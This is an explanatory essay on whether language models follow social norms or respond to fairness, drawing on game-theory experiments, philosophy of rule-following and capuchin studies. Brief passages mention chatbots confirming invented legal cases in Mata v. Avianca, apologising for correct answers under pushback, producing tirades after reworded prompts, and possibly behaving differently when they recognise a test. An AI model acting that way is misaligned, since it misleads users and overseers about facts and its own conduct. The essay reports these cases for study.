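# Do AI systems follow norms and respond to fairness as humans do? The evidence and how to judge it

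## Norm-following, fairness and what it means to attribute them

Social norms are a group's informal rules for how its members should act, such as how to queue, when to return a favour or how to split a bill. People learn these rules from one another, mostly follow them, and react when somebody breaks them. Some norms concern fairness, and economists have long studied those with simple games about dividing money. In recent years researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of the answers look very much like people's. Whether these answers justify saying that a model follows norms or is sensitive to fairness depends partly on the evidence and partly on what those terms mean.

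In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, the money is divided that way; if not, both get nothing. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six language models the responder's part. They told each model that someone would propose a division of $10 (in other runs $100, $1,000 or $10,000), explained the rule, and asked for the lowest share worth accepting and the reason. They repeated each version 50 times, starting afresh each time. The answers from Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, averaged 46.7 per cent. With that minimum, it would reject an offer of $2 out of $10 and get nothing.

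*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) recounts from older experiments that proposers give away slightly more than 40 per cent on average, with an even split the most common choice, and that responders often reject offers they find unfair. If responders wanted only money, they would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as possible. Mistral's refusal therefore resembles human behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an average threshold of 0.23 per cent, which means it would accept almost any offer, much as a responder who wanted only money would.

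If a person refused the $2, most onlookers would say that the offer had offended her sense of fairness. The same inference is much weaker for Mistral, because the $10 existed only in the prompt and the model named a threshold without facing an actual offer. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) comes closer to the human experiment. Its prompt gives a particular offer out of 100 tokens, says that the tokens have real monetary value, and has the model choose between "Accept" and "Reject". However, the model still has nothing to spend the tokens on.

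### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, often billions or more, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The picking usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next fragment across an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. That writing includes etiquette columns, quarrels about inheritance and, very probably, articles about the ultimatum game. The resulting network is good at continuing text but not especially good at answering questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people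 compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers have another language model do the comparing, guided by written principles. Many now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Any of these stages could lead a model to refuse an offer of $2. The model might reproduce what it has read about human players, or it might have absorbed something more general about how people treat stingy offers. Raters may also have preferred answers that sound principled. Araujo and Uhlig consider a "parrot mode", in which models copy responses from the experimental literature, and conclude from the models' written reasons that it plays little or no role. Those reasons are weak evidence, since Araujo and Uhlig also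 warn that stated reasons do not reliably show what produced a choice.

Later training seems to matter a good deal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent to 71.5 per cent across the models, and the developer explained more of the variation than a model's size or generation. Affonso attributes the differences to the developers' training, but the study compares finished models, so it cannot show which part of the training is responsible. General claims about what "AI" does in such games seem mistaken, because the most and least cooperative models differ from each other more than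 the average person differs from either.

### Regularity, conformity and norm-following

The philosopher Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that a shared pattern of behaviour need not be a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but she brushes hers whether or not she expects others to do the same, so the habit is only a regularity.

Two guests at a party leave the last slice of cake uneaten. The first leaves it because he is full. His behaviour is norm-conforming, which means that it matches what a norm requires (here, not taking the last piece), whatever produces it. The second guest is still hungry, but leaves the slice because taking it would be greedy and the others would think so. This is norm-following, which means that her behaviour matches the norm because she is responding to it. An observer could not tell the two guests apart without changing the situation,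 for instance by inviting the first before he has eaten, or by taking the second to a household where whoever is hungry finishes the cake.

People can also be guided by a norm while showing little of the behaviour it calls for. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's report about the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, who mended leaking roofs at night so that neighbours couldn't put them under an obligation by offering help. An observer counting returned favours would have found little evidence of a norm of reciprocity, even though that norm explains why the Ik made the repairs at night.

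### Three accounts of a social norm

Theorists differ on what "responding to the norm" means. Bicchieri explains it through expectations. In "The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of her book, she considers a rule for situations in which people's interests conflict but all could gain from cooperating. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to conform to it provided they believe that enough others conform (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to conform (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that those who expect conformity may punish or reward them, while for others the normative expectation is enough without that belief.

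The key word in the definition is "prefer", because the preference to comply is conditional. Someone who loses the expectations should also lose the wish to comply. This distinguishes norm followers from people who are simply kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bicchieri's benevolent player would rather be betrayed than betray the other player, while a norm follower may have the opposite preference. The condition also means that a norm can exist while nobody currently follows it, if the people who would follow it have stopped expecting others to comply.

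None of this requires conscious thought. Bicchieri presents her definition as a rational reconstruction, holds that people often comply automatically, and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that appear when circumstances change. That makes her account easier to apply to a machine than it first seems, although philosophers dispute whether a language model can follow a norm at all. Her account suggests testing Mistral by telling it that everybody in this group accepts small offers and nobody thinks worse of those who make them, then seeing whether the 46.7 per cent figure changes.

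Psychologists and evolutionary theorists have tended to study norms by starting with the creature that has them. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys this work and calls the approach "cognitive-evolutionary". On this view, humans have a capacity to acquire the norms of whatever community they live in, comply with them, and enforce them on others. Children acquire many norms without being deliberately taught. Enforcement ranges from disapproving looks and gossip to exclusion and violence. A responder that refuses a low offer in an ultimatum game shows at most part of this capacity. We would also want to know whether it can learn an unfamiliar rule and whether it objects when someone else is the victim.

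Researchers have not settled how the capacity to follow norms works, even in humans. They disagree about whether it is an inborn specialisation or a product of general learning, how far it runs automatically, and whether people value compliance for its own sake or for what it brings them. They also disagree about whether the mind stores norms as sentence-like rules. One proposal is that it stores them in models that guide skilled action, and another is that it stores them in learned maps of where rewards lie. A third allows that some norms are not represented in any individual mind and emerge from repeated interaction.

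The third account defines norms by how a community reacts to behaviour. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. Sanctions are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. It must also hold generally among strangers, which excludes a family's private customs. Some norms, such as laws and proverbs, have a standard wording, but people can also agree on what breaches a norm that has none, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

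On this account, we can establish that a norm against stingy offers exists by watching how people treat those who make them, without knowing what anyone is thinking. A model could then learn which behaviour draws disapproval from what people have written. Feedback in training somewhat resembles a sanction, since a rater who marks an answer down conveys disapproval. Whether it is a sanction in the full sense is open to argument, because the rater is shaping a product and the model cannot sanction the rater in return.

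### Measuring sensitivity to fairness

The ultimatum game is an imperfect measure of generosity, because a proposer who offers half may only be afraid of rejection. In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other must accept the result, so fear of rejection cannot explain why a dictator gives money away.

Third-party punishment adds an observer. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes an experiment with people and language models in which a dictator divides 30 points between himself and a receiver. An observer with 10 points sees the division and can either leave it alone or reduce the dictator's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of her points, which varies from 0 to 9. She was not the one who got a bad deal and earns nothing by intervening, so this is the game closest to enforcing a norm.

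Economists often summarise choices in such games with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For player i, facing player j, it reads:

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

U_i is the player's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers, and x_i and x_j are what the player and the other player receive. The first term is the player's own money. The second applies only when the other player gets more, and multiplies the gap by α, the weight on being behind (disadvantageous inequity). The third applies only when the player gets more, and multiplies the gap by β, the weight on being ahead (advantageous inequity). Someone with α and β both at zero cares only about their own money. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), which fitted the formula to a model's choices, gives typical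 human values of about 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

If the responder accepts an offer of $2 out of $10, they end up $6 behind, so their utility is 2 − 6α. Rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of zero, so the responder refuses if α is above one third. In general, a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 27 to 33 per cent for the human values just given. Mistral's average threshold of 46.7 per cent would need an α of about 7, and a responder who demanded exactly half would need an infinite α. Araujo and Uhlig describe Mistral as insisting on an even split, with considerable variation. That looks more like a rule, "half or nothing", than a distaste for inequality weighed against money, though the formula does not explain where such a rule would come from.

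The formula is just as limited when applied to people, because it contains nothing about what others do or expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) therefore warns against confusing inequity aversion with a social norm. Inequity aversion is a stable disposition towards a fixed principle, whereas a social norm belongs to a group and compliance with it depends on expectations. The encyclopedia's example is a flatmate who keeps the shared bathroom clean if he believes that the others do. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) examines whether social preferences or moral concerns drive people's rejections, and cites a finding that responders are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves. A refusal by a person or an AI system could therefore come from inequity aversion without any norm-following.

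### Four claims about the same refusal

Someone who says that Mistral "cares about fairness" could mean any of several things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim, a behavioural one, is that the model's choices match human choices across a stated range of situations. A threshold for four sums of money is initial evidence for this, but the range matters because a match can fail just outside it. The smaller of the two Meta Llama models that Araujo and Uhlig tested demanded at least half in most versions of the game, but accepted small offers when it played for itself against another AI.

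Varying the situation also helps to rule out explanations of the same behaviour that don't involve the trait. In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) varied the dictator game by multiplying whatever the dictator gives away. Suppose that each dollar given becomes four, as in one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). A dictator with $100 who wants equality should then give $20, which leaves both players with $80. A dictator who gives $50 out of habit keeps $50, while the other player gets $200. Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that the donations of ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, reflected a focal point (a number that stands out), and that the later ChatGPT-4o's donations fitted altruism better than inequality aversion. In the ordinary dictator game, an even split by either model would have looked like fairness.

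A functional claim goes further, holding that some internal state plays the role in the system that the trait plays in a person, across varied situations. A person's sense of unfairness affects which offers she refuses, what she offers when the roles reverse, and how she judges a quarrel between strangers. To support a functional claim about Mistral, researchers would look for a state that has several of these effects, and then change it. They can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and steer the network by adding a chosen direction to them. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares ultimatum-game responders at baseline, with a persona written into the prompt, and under steering. The functional claim would have some support if the same change raised Mistral's threshold for accepting offers, made its own offers more even,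 and made it readier to punish a stingy dictator, but not if the change only made the word "reject" more likely.

The same-mechanism claim is that the process producing the behaviour is organised as it is in humans. Similar behaviour is not enough to show this, since a quartz watch and a pendulum clock both keep time but work differently. Testing the claim requires comparing the processes themselves, and researchers still disagree about how human normative cognition works. Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as "predictive pattern completion", an operation much like a language model's. But they defend this as a useful way to think about people, not as a description of how people really are, so it seems a poor basis for concluding that Mistral refuses $2 by a human process.

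A different kind of claim is that a system has standing, meaning that it is properly held to norms and can answer for breaking them. This claim matters most if norms serve to make people accountable to one another, as they do in the account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues described in the encyclopedia's entry on social norms. A human responder who turns down $2 gives up money to rebuke the proposer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) takes the view, as earlier work does, that a machine's rejection lacks this social meaning because it is not an act of norm enforcement. A more human-looking rejection threshold would not answer that objection, and perhaps no finding about the inside of the network would either. Standing depends on whether the system itself can meaningfully be blamed, apologize and make redress, or whether only the developer and the user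 can. It may not require human psychology, since people hold companies to their promises without assuming that companies have minds.

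## Arguments over whether an AI system can follow a norm

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no experiment with a game could show that a language model follows a norm. Others think current models are already partway to following norms. The two sides are often arguing about different claims. For instance, even if no model can answer for its conduct, a model's choices might still match human ones. So it helps to ask which of the four claims (behavioural, functional, same-mechanism or standing) each argument would refute if it were sound.

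### What makes it true that someone follows this rule?

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the oldest of these arguments, which was not about machines, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke sharpened it in 1982. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Wittgenstein's point that if following a rule only meant interpreting it, any action could agree with the rule under some interpretation.

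Kripke's version uses addition, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

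Kripke asks what fact about you makes "plus" mean addition, without doubting arithmetic itself. Every sum you have ever done also fits "quus", a rule that matches addition on those sums but differs on some you haven't done. Your past answers are finite in number, and any finite set of answers fits countless rules that give different answers in new cases. The sceptic in Kripke's argument concludes that nothing in your past use makes it true that you were following one of these rules and not another.

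The same puzzle arises for fairness. The sums in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment went up to $10,000. A model that demanded half every time would fit the rule "refuse less than half", but it would also fit "refuse less than half of any sum up to $10,000, and accept any share of a larger sum". This second rule seems as contrived as quus. A more plausible alternative is "refuse less than half when the prompt resembles a published experiment". Something like it may be true of the smaller Llama model, which stopped demanding half when it played for itself against another AI.

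One reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what someone would answer if asked. A language model's dispositions are unusually definite, since its parameters determine the probability of each answer to any prompt it can take in. Barman and colleagues object that this leaves the question open, because we would still need a reason to call the disposition adding rather than quadding. Dispositions also include mistakes. If a child keeps forgetting to carry the one, we say that she adds badly, not that she follows some other rule perfectly. Similarly, we couldn't identify a model's errors just from a full list of what it would answer.

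Kripke's own answer was that a way of continuing is correct because it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues think this leaves machines worse off than people, because other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. This is partly right, but users also correct models in conversation, and developers can train on what users tell them. The main difference may be how long a correction lasts. The first part of the problem is no worse for a machine, since a person also does only finitely many sums in a lifetime, and they all fit quus as well as plus. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as models of consistencies in behaviour, not as their source. If so, neither people nor machines needed the missing fact about which rule they follow.

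Barman and colleagues also tested models on additions with more digits than the models had seen in training. Accuracy was close to perfect within the trained lengths and collapsed beyond them. They examined six remedies from earlier research, and many extended the range, but none prevented the collapse. They argue that a system that had learned to add should get worse gradually, as people do when they lose track of a long sum.

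This is good evidence about what those models learned, but that is an ordinary question, separate from Kripke's. His sceptic would be just as dissatisfied with a model that never failed. The ordinary question is more useful for anyone studying fairness because it raises doubts about particular kinds of claim, namely behavioural claims that go beyond the situations tested and functional claims that rest on behaviour alone. Kripke's deeper problem applies equally to all claims about rule-following, including those we make about each other.

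### The argument from optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, attributes the problem to how developers train models. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms. A rule is an explicit constraint that a programmer can write down, such as "do not output X". A norm is a standard that also applies to situations nobody foresaw, such as "do not assert something without enough evidence", and no finite list of rules is equivalent to it. This definition is broader than Bicchieri's, which concerns what a group's members expect of each other. Sarma's example is the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said yes.

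Sarma sets two conditions for responding to norms. The first, "incommensurability", is that the system treats some boundaries as ones it must not cross, whatever it could gain. The second, "apophatic responsiveness", is that an alarm halts the system when such a boundary is threatened, without first calculating whether halting is worthwhile. Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot when the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing a course from the bad readings, while the pilot stops relying on them because continuing is not permissible. Sarma argues that the alarm can't itself be a reasoning process, because a faulty process can't be relied on to detect its own faults, and a second process that checked the first would need a third to check it.

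The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system can respond to norms only if it meets both conditions.
2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback squeezes every value into a single score, so each boundary has a price.
3. A system trained in this way always goes for the highest-scoring output, so it never simply stops.
4. Therefore no such system can respond to norms, at any size.

To illustrate the second step, Sarma supposes that accuracy adds 100 points to the score. The system will then give up accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 points for user satisfaction. On this view, training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it only adds a heavily weighted preference, which a cleverly worded prompt can outweigh. A separate filter that blocks bad outputs manages the system from outside.

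One objection is that reward also shapes human learning, and natural selection shaped the brain that does the learning. Sarma replies that selection favoured whatever led to more descendants but produced mechanisms with their own logic. People don't calculate their reproductive fitness from moment to moment, so they can suspend the pursuit of a reward. Sarma says that in an AI system trained by optimisation, maximising an objective determines every step.

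This reply seems to undo the argument. The score shapes the network during training, but it is normally absent when somebody later uses the model. The fragment that the network then finds most probable may not be the one a reward model would have scored highest. So the trained network is related to its reward much as Sarma says the brain is related to natural selection. We can't tell from the form of the training objective whether training has left a particular network with anything that works as a boundary. Sarma considers whether models contain internal representations of norms, and answers that these still end in a number when the model writes. But a person's scruples also have to end in some signal to her muscles, so this answer doesn't distinguish models from people.

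The first premise is very demanding too. Economists usually model human norm-following as something that has a price. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou give a simple formula of this kind, for a person who cooperates less than the norm asks:

u_i = x_i − γ_i(c_i − c*)²

Here u_i is the person's utility, x_i is the money they receive, c_i is how much they cooperate, c* is how much cooperation the norm requires, and γ_i is how strongly they want to follow it. Anyone with an ordinary γ_i will break the norm for enough money. If that describes most people, then requiring incommensurability rules out ordinary human norm-followers as well as AI systems. Sarma answers that people keep the capacity to stop even when they fail to use it. But Sarma also holds that outside observation can establish that this capacity is absent but never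 that it is present, which makes the answer hard to check.

If the argument worked, it would defeat the functional claim, the same-mechanism claim and the claim of standing. It would not defeat the behavioural claim, because Sarma expects larger models to imitate norm-governed behaviour increasingly well. Even if the argument fails, a refusal that gives way when someone rewords the request is poor evidence of an internal state that works as a norm does in a person, whatever produced the refusal.

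### Standing as something a practice confers

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks it is a mistake to look inside the machine for what it lacks. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. When you assert something, you take on a commitment. Other people keep track of it, ask for your reasons, and stop taking your word if the reasons are bad.

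Fenoglio argues that a system can produce outputs that fit a rule without following it. A rule-follower must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them, and where they bear the consequences. In exchanges with a language model, only the humans have such a place. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when somebody acts on it, and an output has no normative force unless a human takes it up. Fenoglio concludes that the model has no normative standing and that making it more capable would not give it any. Similarly, a spectator who knows the rules of football better than the referee still can't send a player off. Fenoglio calls the criterion "positional", and a model can't meet it by passing a behavioural test.

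He allows that future institutions might give AI systems a position of this kind. His argument therefore counts against the claim of standing under present institutions, and it does not depend on any weakness in today's models. It has little bearing on the behavioural claim, or on a functional claim about what an internal state does.

The further step from "has no standing" to "follows no rule" is less convincing. A four-year-old who waits for her turn because that is how the game goes seems to be following a norm, even though her parents are responsible for whatever she breaks. Fenoglio could say that the adults who correct her are already bringing her into the practice. But people correct models as well. He says that is different because a model takes on no commitments, which is the point in dispute.

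Some experiments have found conventions emerging among interacting models. Fenoglio holds that these count as norms only if humans adopt them at some stage. Leibo and colleagues define a norm by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, a definition that does not obviously require the sanctions to come from humans. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, agree with Fenoglio that machine outputs have no authority of their own, but add that people can turn a machine's recurring wording into norms by repeatedly adopting it.

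### What people find appropriate when a machine decides

If standing depends on a practice, it matters how people judge what machines do. Niszczota and Antoniou studied this with a method that economists use to measure norms. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. The bonus gives them a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate, not just their own opinion.

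In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. About half of them read that a person had chosen the division, and the rest read that the person had let a language model choose it. Both groups rated the even split highest. But the eight divisions that gave the recipient £0 to £7 got lower ratings when a model had chosen them. The gap was largest, at 0.21, when the recipient got £4.

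The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, was about rejecting offers in an ultimatum game. Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that people would find it less appropriate for a model to reject a human's offer than for a human to do so, reasoning that people see enforcing norms as a job for moral agents. They found no significant difference across all offers (p = 0.17), though this doesn't prove that people see none. For an offer of nothing, where a rejection most plainly enforces fairness, the model's rejection scored about 0.1 lower for appropriateness than a human's. That gap was significant in one of their analyses but not in their offer-by-offer tests, which correct for the number of comparisons.

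A third group rated a human's rejection of a model's offer. Participants found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but they found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a machine being too generous with the money of the person it acts for.

So people apply norms to what machines do, and have no strong objection to a machine turning down an unfair split. This is relevant to one half of the claim of standing, that a system is properly held to norms, but not to the other half, that the system can answer for breaking them. The model always acted for a person, who could be blamed, and the participants rated actions without saying who was responsible for them. People can accept a machine enforcing a norm without expecting it to justify itself, as most drivers do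 with speed cameras. A survey also can't settle whether it is proper to hold machines to norms, although on Fenoglio's view a lasting change in what people expect of machines would be part of a change in the practice itself.

### The case that models already have some normative competence

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, are far more open to the idea that a machine could follow norms. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who defines a person as someone with two "moral powers", a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. A sense of justice includes understanding and applying principles of justice, and being moved to act *from* them rather than merely in accordance with them. That distinction is close to the one between norm-following and norm-conforming behaviour.

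Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why a system without feelings couldn't act from a principle. They draw on Rawls, who wanted to separate committed citizens from those who comply while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power shifted. On their reading, the second group falls short because its compliance is fragile, regardless of what complying feels like. Acting from a principle then means having a disposition to follow it that holds up as circumstances change, even when breaking the principle would be advantageous.

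They also claim that frontier models already show "considerable normative competence", meaning a general capacity to judge and act in the light of moral norms. (Researchers who run experiments on learning new norms use the term for a different skill, the ability to find out which norms a group enforces and to act on them.) They point out that models can explain the main moral theories at graduate level, pick out what matters morally in new cases, and give more consistent judgments than people typically do when the framing changes. Models can also govern their behaviour by long documents that go well beyond lists of permitted and forbidden acts, such as the constitution that the AI company Anthropic has written for Claude.

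Most of these reasons concern the statements models can produce about norms, which are weaker evidence of how the models will act. Kilov and colleagues reported in 2025 that raters put models' moral reasoning at human level or better when the morally important features of a case were clear, but below human level when they were not. This finding is cited in support of the argument, but it also limits it.

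Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves don't believe that any current system has the capacities that personhood requires, and they doubt that a network of today's kind could have them without further machinery around it. They don't expect these capacities to appear as models improve, so designers would have to build them in. They also warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. But researchers can put the same model through many versions of a situation, for instance as part of a majority and then of a minority, and can look inside it for the principle behind its behaviour. Nobody can do this with a person, whose motives we mostly take on trust.

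One difficulty with their account of acting from a principle is that they would allow a component that monitors the system and blocks forbidden actions to play the role that moral motivation plays in people. A man whose minder catches his hand every time he reaches for somebody's wallet never steals, whatever the circumstances, but he isn't honest. Robust compliance therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for acting from a principle, and Sarma's complaint about outside filters has some force here. One could reply that the man and the minder together make up an honest unit, so the judgment depends heavily on where we draw the boundary of "the system".

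The other difficulty is specific to social norms, because on Bicchieri's account the wish to comply with them depends on expectations. If a model kept splitting money evenly after learning that nobody in the group does so or expects it, it would have the robust disposition that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask for, but it wouldn't be following a social norm. A good test would therefore check whether the model's choice changes when expectations change, but not when only the temptation to break the norm changes.

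If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, the functional claim could be true of an AI system even if the same-mechanism claim is false, since they expect AI systems to follow norms through different mechanisms than humans do. They also disagree with Fenoglio about standing. They think the right capacities would be enough to make a system a person with claims on the rest of us, while Fenoglio thinks no set of capacities could.

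### Missing stakes, and the model as an actor

In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Browning and LeCun argue that people are bound by norms and don't just conform to them. Others punish those who break norms, and anger, shame and worry about reputation give the punishment its force. Browning and LeCun conclude that chatbots, which feel no shame and have no reputation to defend, loosely conform to our norms without being bound by them.

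Their evidence dates from when Microsoft and Google had just added chatbots to their search engines. A slightly different prompt could make a chatbot produce a racist tirade, and it might apologise for a correct answer if the user called it wrong. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A better-behaved model still has no friends to lose, though, so the premise about stakes doesn't depend on how chatbots behaved then.

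It is less clear that norm-following needs such stakes. Shame may lead people to comply without being part of what compliance is, and Bicchieri allows that some people comply without fearing punishment. So the argument mainly counts against the same-mechanism claim. If anger makes people refuse $2 out of $10, a process without anything like anger is organised differently. To defeat the functional claim as well, Browning and LeCun would have to show that nothing else in the system serves the same function. Some models produce reports of emotion when they play punishment games, but these reports may just be learned text.

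Stakes matter more for standing, because a sanction has little effect on something with nothing to lose. The company behind a chatbot has money and a reputation to lose, and Browning and LeCun note how hard developers work to protect their reputations. This is a reason to hold the company accountable instead of the model.

In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose instead that we think of a chatbot as playing a character suggested by its training and the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly first settles on an object. A model may say that it has thought of one, but if you rerun its final answer several times from the same point, it can name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies, so it need not have settled on any object. Similarly, Mistral's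 refusal of $2 might show only that it can play the part of someone who minds unfair offers.

If a model is playing a part, that would explain how it can be fair in one prompt and greedy in the next. This leaves the behavioural claim intact but offers another explanation for the evidence behind the functional claim. The strength of this explanation depends on how stable the character is. If a sentence in the prompt is enough to replace a fair player with a selfish one, it seems wrong to call the model itself sensitive to fairness. But training might give a model one character that it keeps in nearly every use, with the same internal state shaping the offers that character refuses, the offers it makes and the players it punishes. In that case, saying that the model is only playing a part would do little to weaken the functional claim, because there might be no other conduct to contrast with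 the part.

The comparison with actors is also awkward on the question of standing. If an actor playing a thief really steals an audience member's wallet, we blame the actor, not the character. When a model playing a part does real damage, there may be nobody behind the part to blame except the people who built or deployed the model.

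## What research on animals shows about testing fairness and norms

Animals can't tell us why they refuse food, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether some do so because they mind unequal treatment. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often turned down a piece of cucumber when another monkey was getting grapes for the same work. Other researchers then repeated the experiment on many species, suggested simpler explanations and designed controls to test them. The case for a sense of fairness in monkeys is weaker now than it looked in 2003, and the reasons matter for anyone making a similar claim about a language model.

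### The capuchin experiment

Brosnan and de Waal put two brown capuchin monkeys side by side. An experimenter gave each monkey in turn a rock to use as a token, and handed over a piece of food when the monkey gave the token back. One of the two, the subject, always received cucumber. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, describe four conditions, which differed in what happened next door:

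- In the equity condition, the partner also exchanged a token for cucumber.
- In the inequity condition, the partner exchanged a token for a grape, which capuchins much prefer.
- In the effort control, the partner got a grape without exchanging anything.
- In the food control, there was no partner, and the experimenter put the grape into the empty space.

A monkey could refuse by keeping the token or leaving the cucumber uneaten, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. The monkeys refused more often in the inequity condition and the effort control than in the equity condition. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins are averse to inequity, meaning they will give up food when a partner gets more. Brosnan has argued that such an aversion would protect animals that cooperate with non-relatives from partners who exploit them. But the monkeys also refused more often in the food control,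 when no other monkey got the grape, and much of the later dispute concerns this result.

There is another difficulty. The partner kept her grape whatever the subject did, so a monkey that refused her cucumber fell even further behind. Suppose that the grape is worth g to her and the cucumber c, and that α is her weight on being behind in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Her utility is then:

- c − α(g − c) if she accepts
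- −αg if she refuses

Accepting the cucumber is better by c(1 + α), which is positive however much the monkey dislikes being behind. So a monkey that cared only about food and inequality, in the way the formula describes, would always take it. When a responder in an ultimatum game refuses, however, both players get nothing, which removes the inequality.

People's behavior is just as puzzling. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, compare the monkeys' task to the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps her share even if the responder refuses. Human responders still often refuse unfair offers, probably as an emotional reaction to unfairness. The monkeys could have had a similar reaction. A dislike of unequal outcomes can't be the whole explanation for either species, because refusing makes the outcome more unequal.

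### Disappointment as a rival explanation

A monkey that has just seen a grape may find cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. If the capuchins refused cucumber for this reason, they were not comparing their own outcome with another monkey's (social comparison).

Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing the subject a better food that no other animal gets. Brosnan and de Waal did this by putting a grape in an empty cage. Researchers can also hold up a grape before the exchange and then give both monkeys cucumber. If subjects refuse as often in these conditions as when a partner gets the grape, researchers need not suppose that they mind the partner's better treatment.

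Jan Engelmann and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the animals might be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them the good food and didn't. They called this social disappointment. To test it, they had a machine hand out the food in some conditions, since an animal presumably expects less consideration from a machine than from a familiar person. The table shows the conditions in which each explanation predicts more refusals than when no better food is visible.

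| What the subject sees | Inequity aversion | Disappointment about food | Disappointment in the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives a partner the grape | More | More | More |
| A person puts the grape in an empty cage | No more | More | More |
| A person shows a grape, then gives both animals cucumber | No more | More | More |
| A machine gives a partner the grape | More | More | No more |
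| A machine drops the grape into an empty cage | No more | More | No more |

The first row is the condition that made the capuchins famous, and it can't distinguish between the explanations at all.

Engelmann's team had nine chimpanzees exchange a tool for food. The chimpanzees refused the food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did, and a partner's presence did not make them refuse more. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, ran a similar test in which 12 macaques pulled a lever for food. When a person served the food, the median monkey refused 16.7 per cent of it with a well-fed partner next door and 25 per cent with nobody there. When a machine served it, the figures were 0 and 4.2 per cent. Inequity aversion predicts more refusals with a partner there than without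 one.

Disappointment in the experimenter doesn't explain everything either. Titchener and colleagues added a control in which both monkeys received the poor food while the good food stayed in view. Hardly any monkey refused, even when the food came from a person who could have given them something better. The researchers suggest that the monkeys may not have expected the good food because the experimenter never reached for it. They think more than one factor affected the results, including monkeys' tendency to eat more readily in company.

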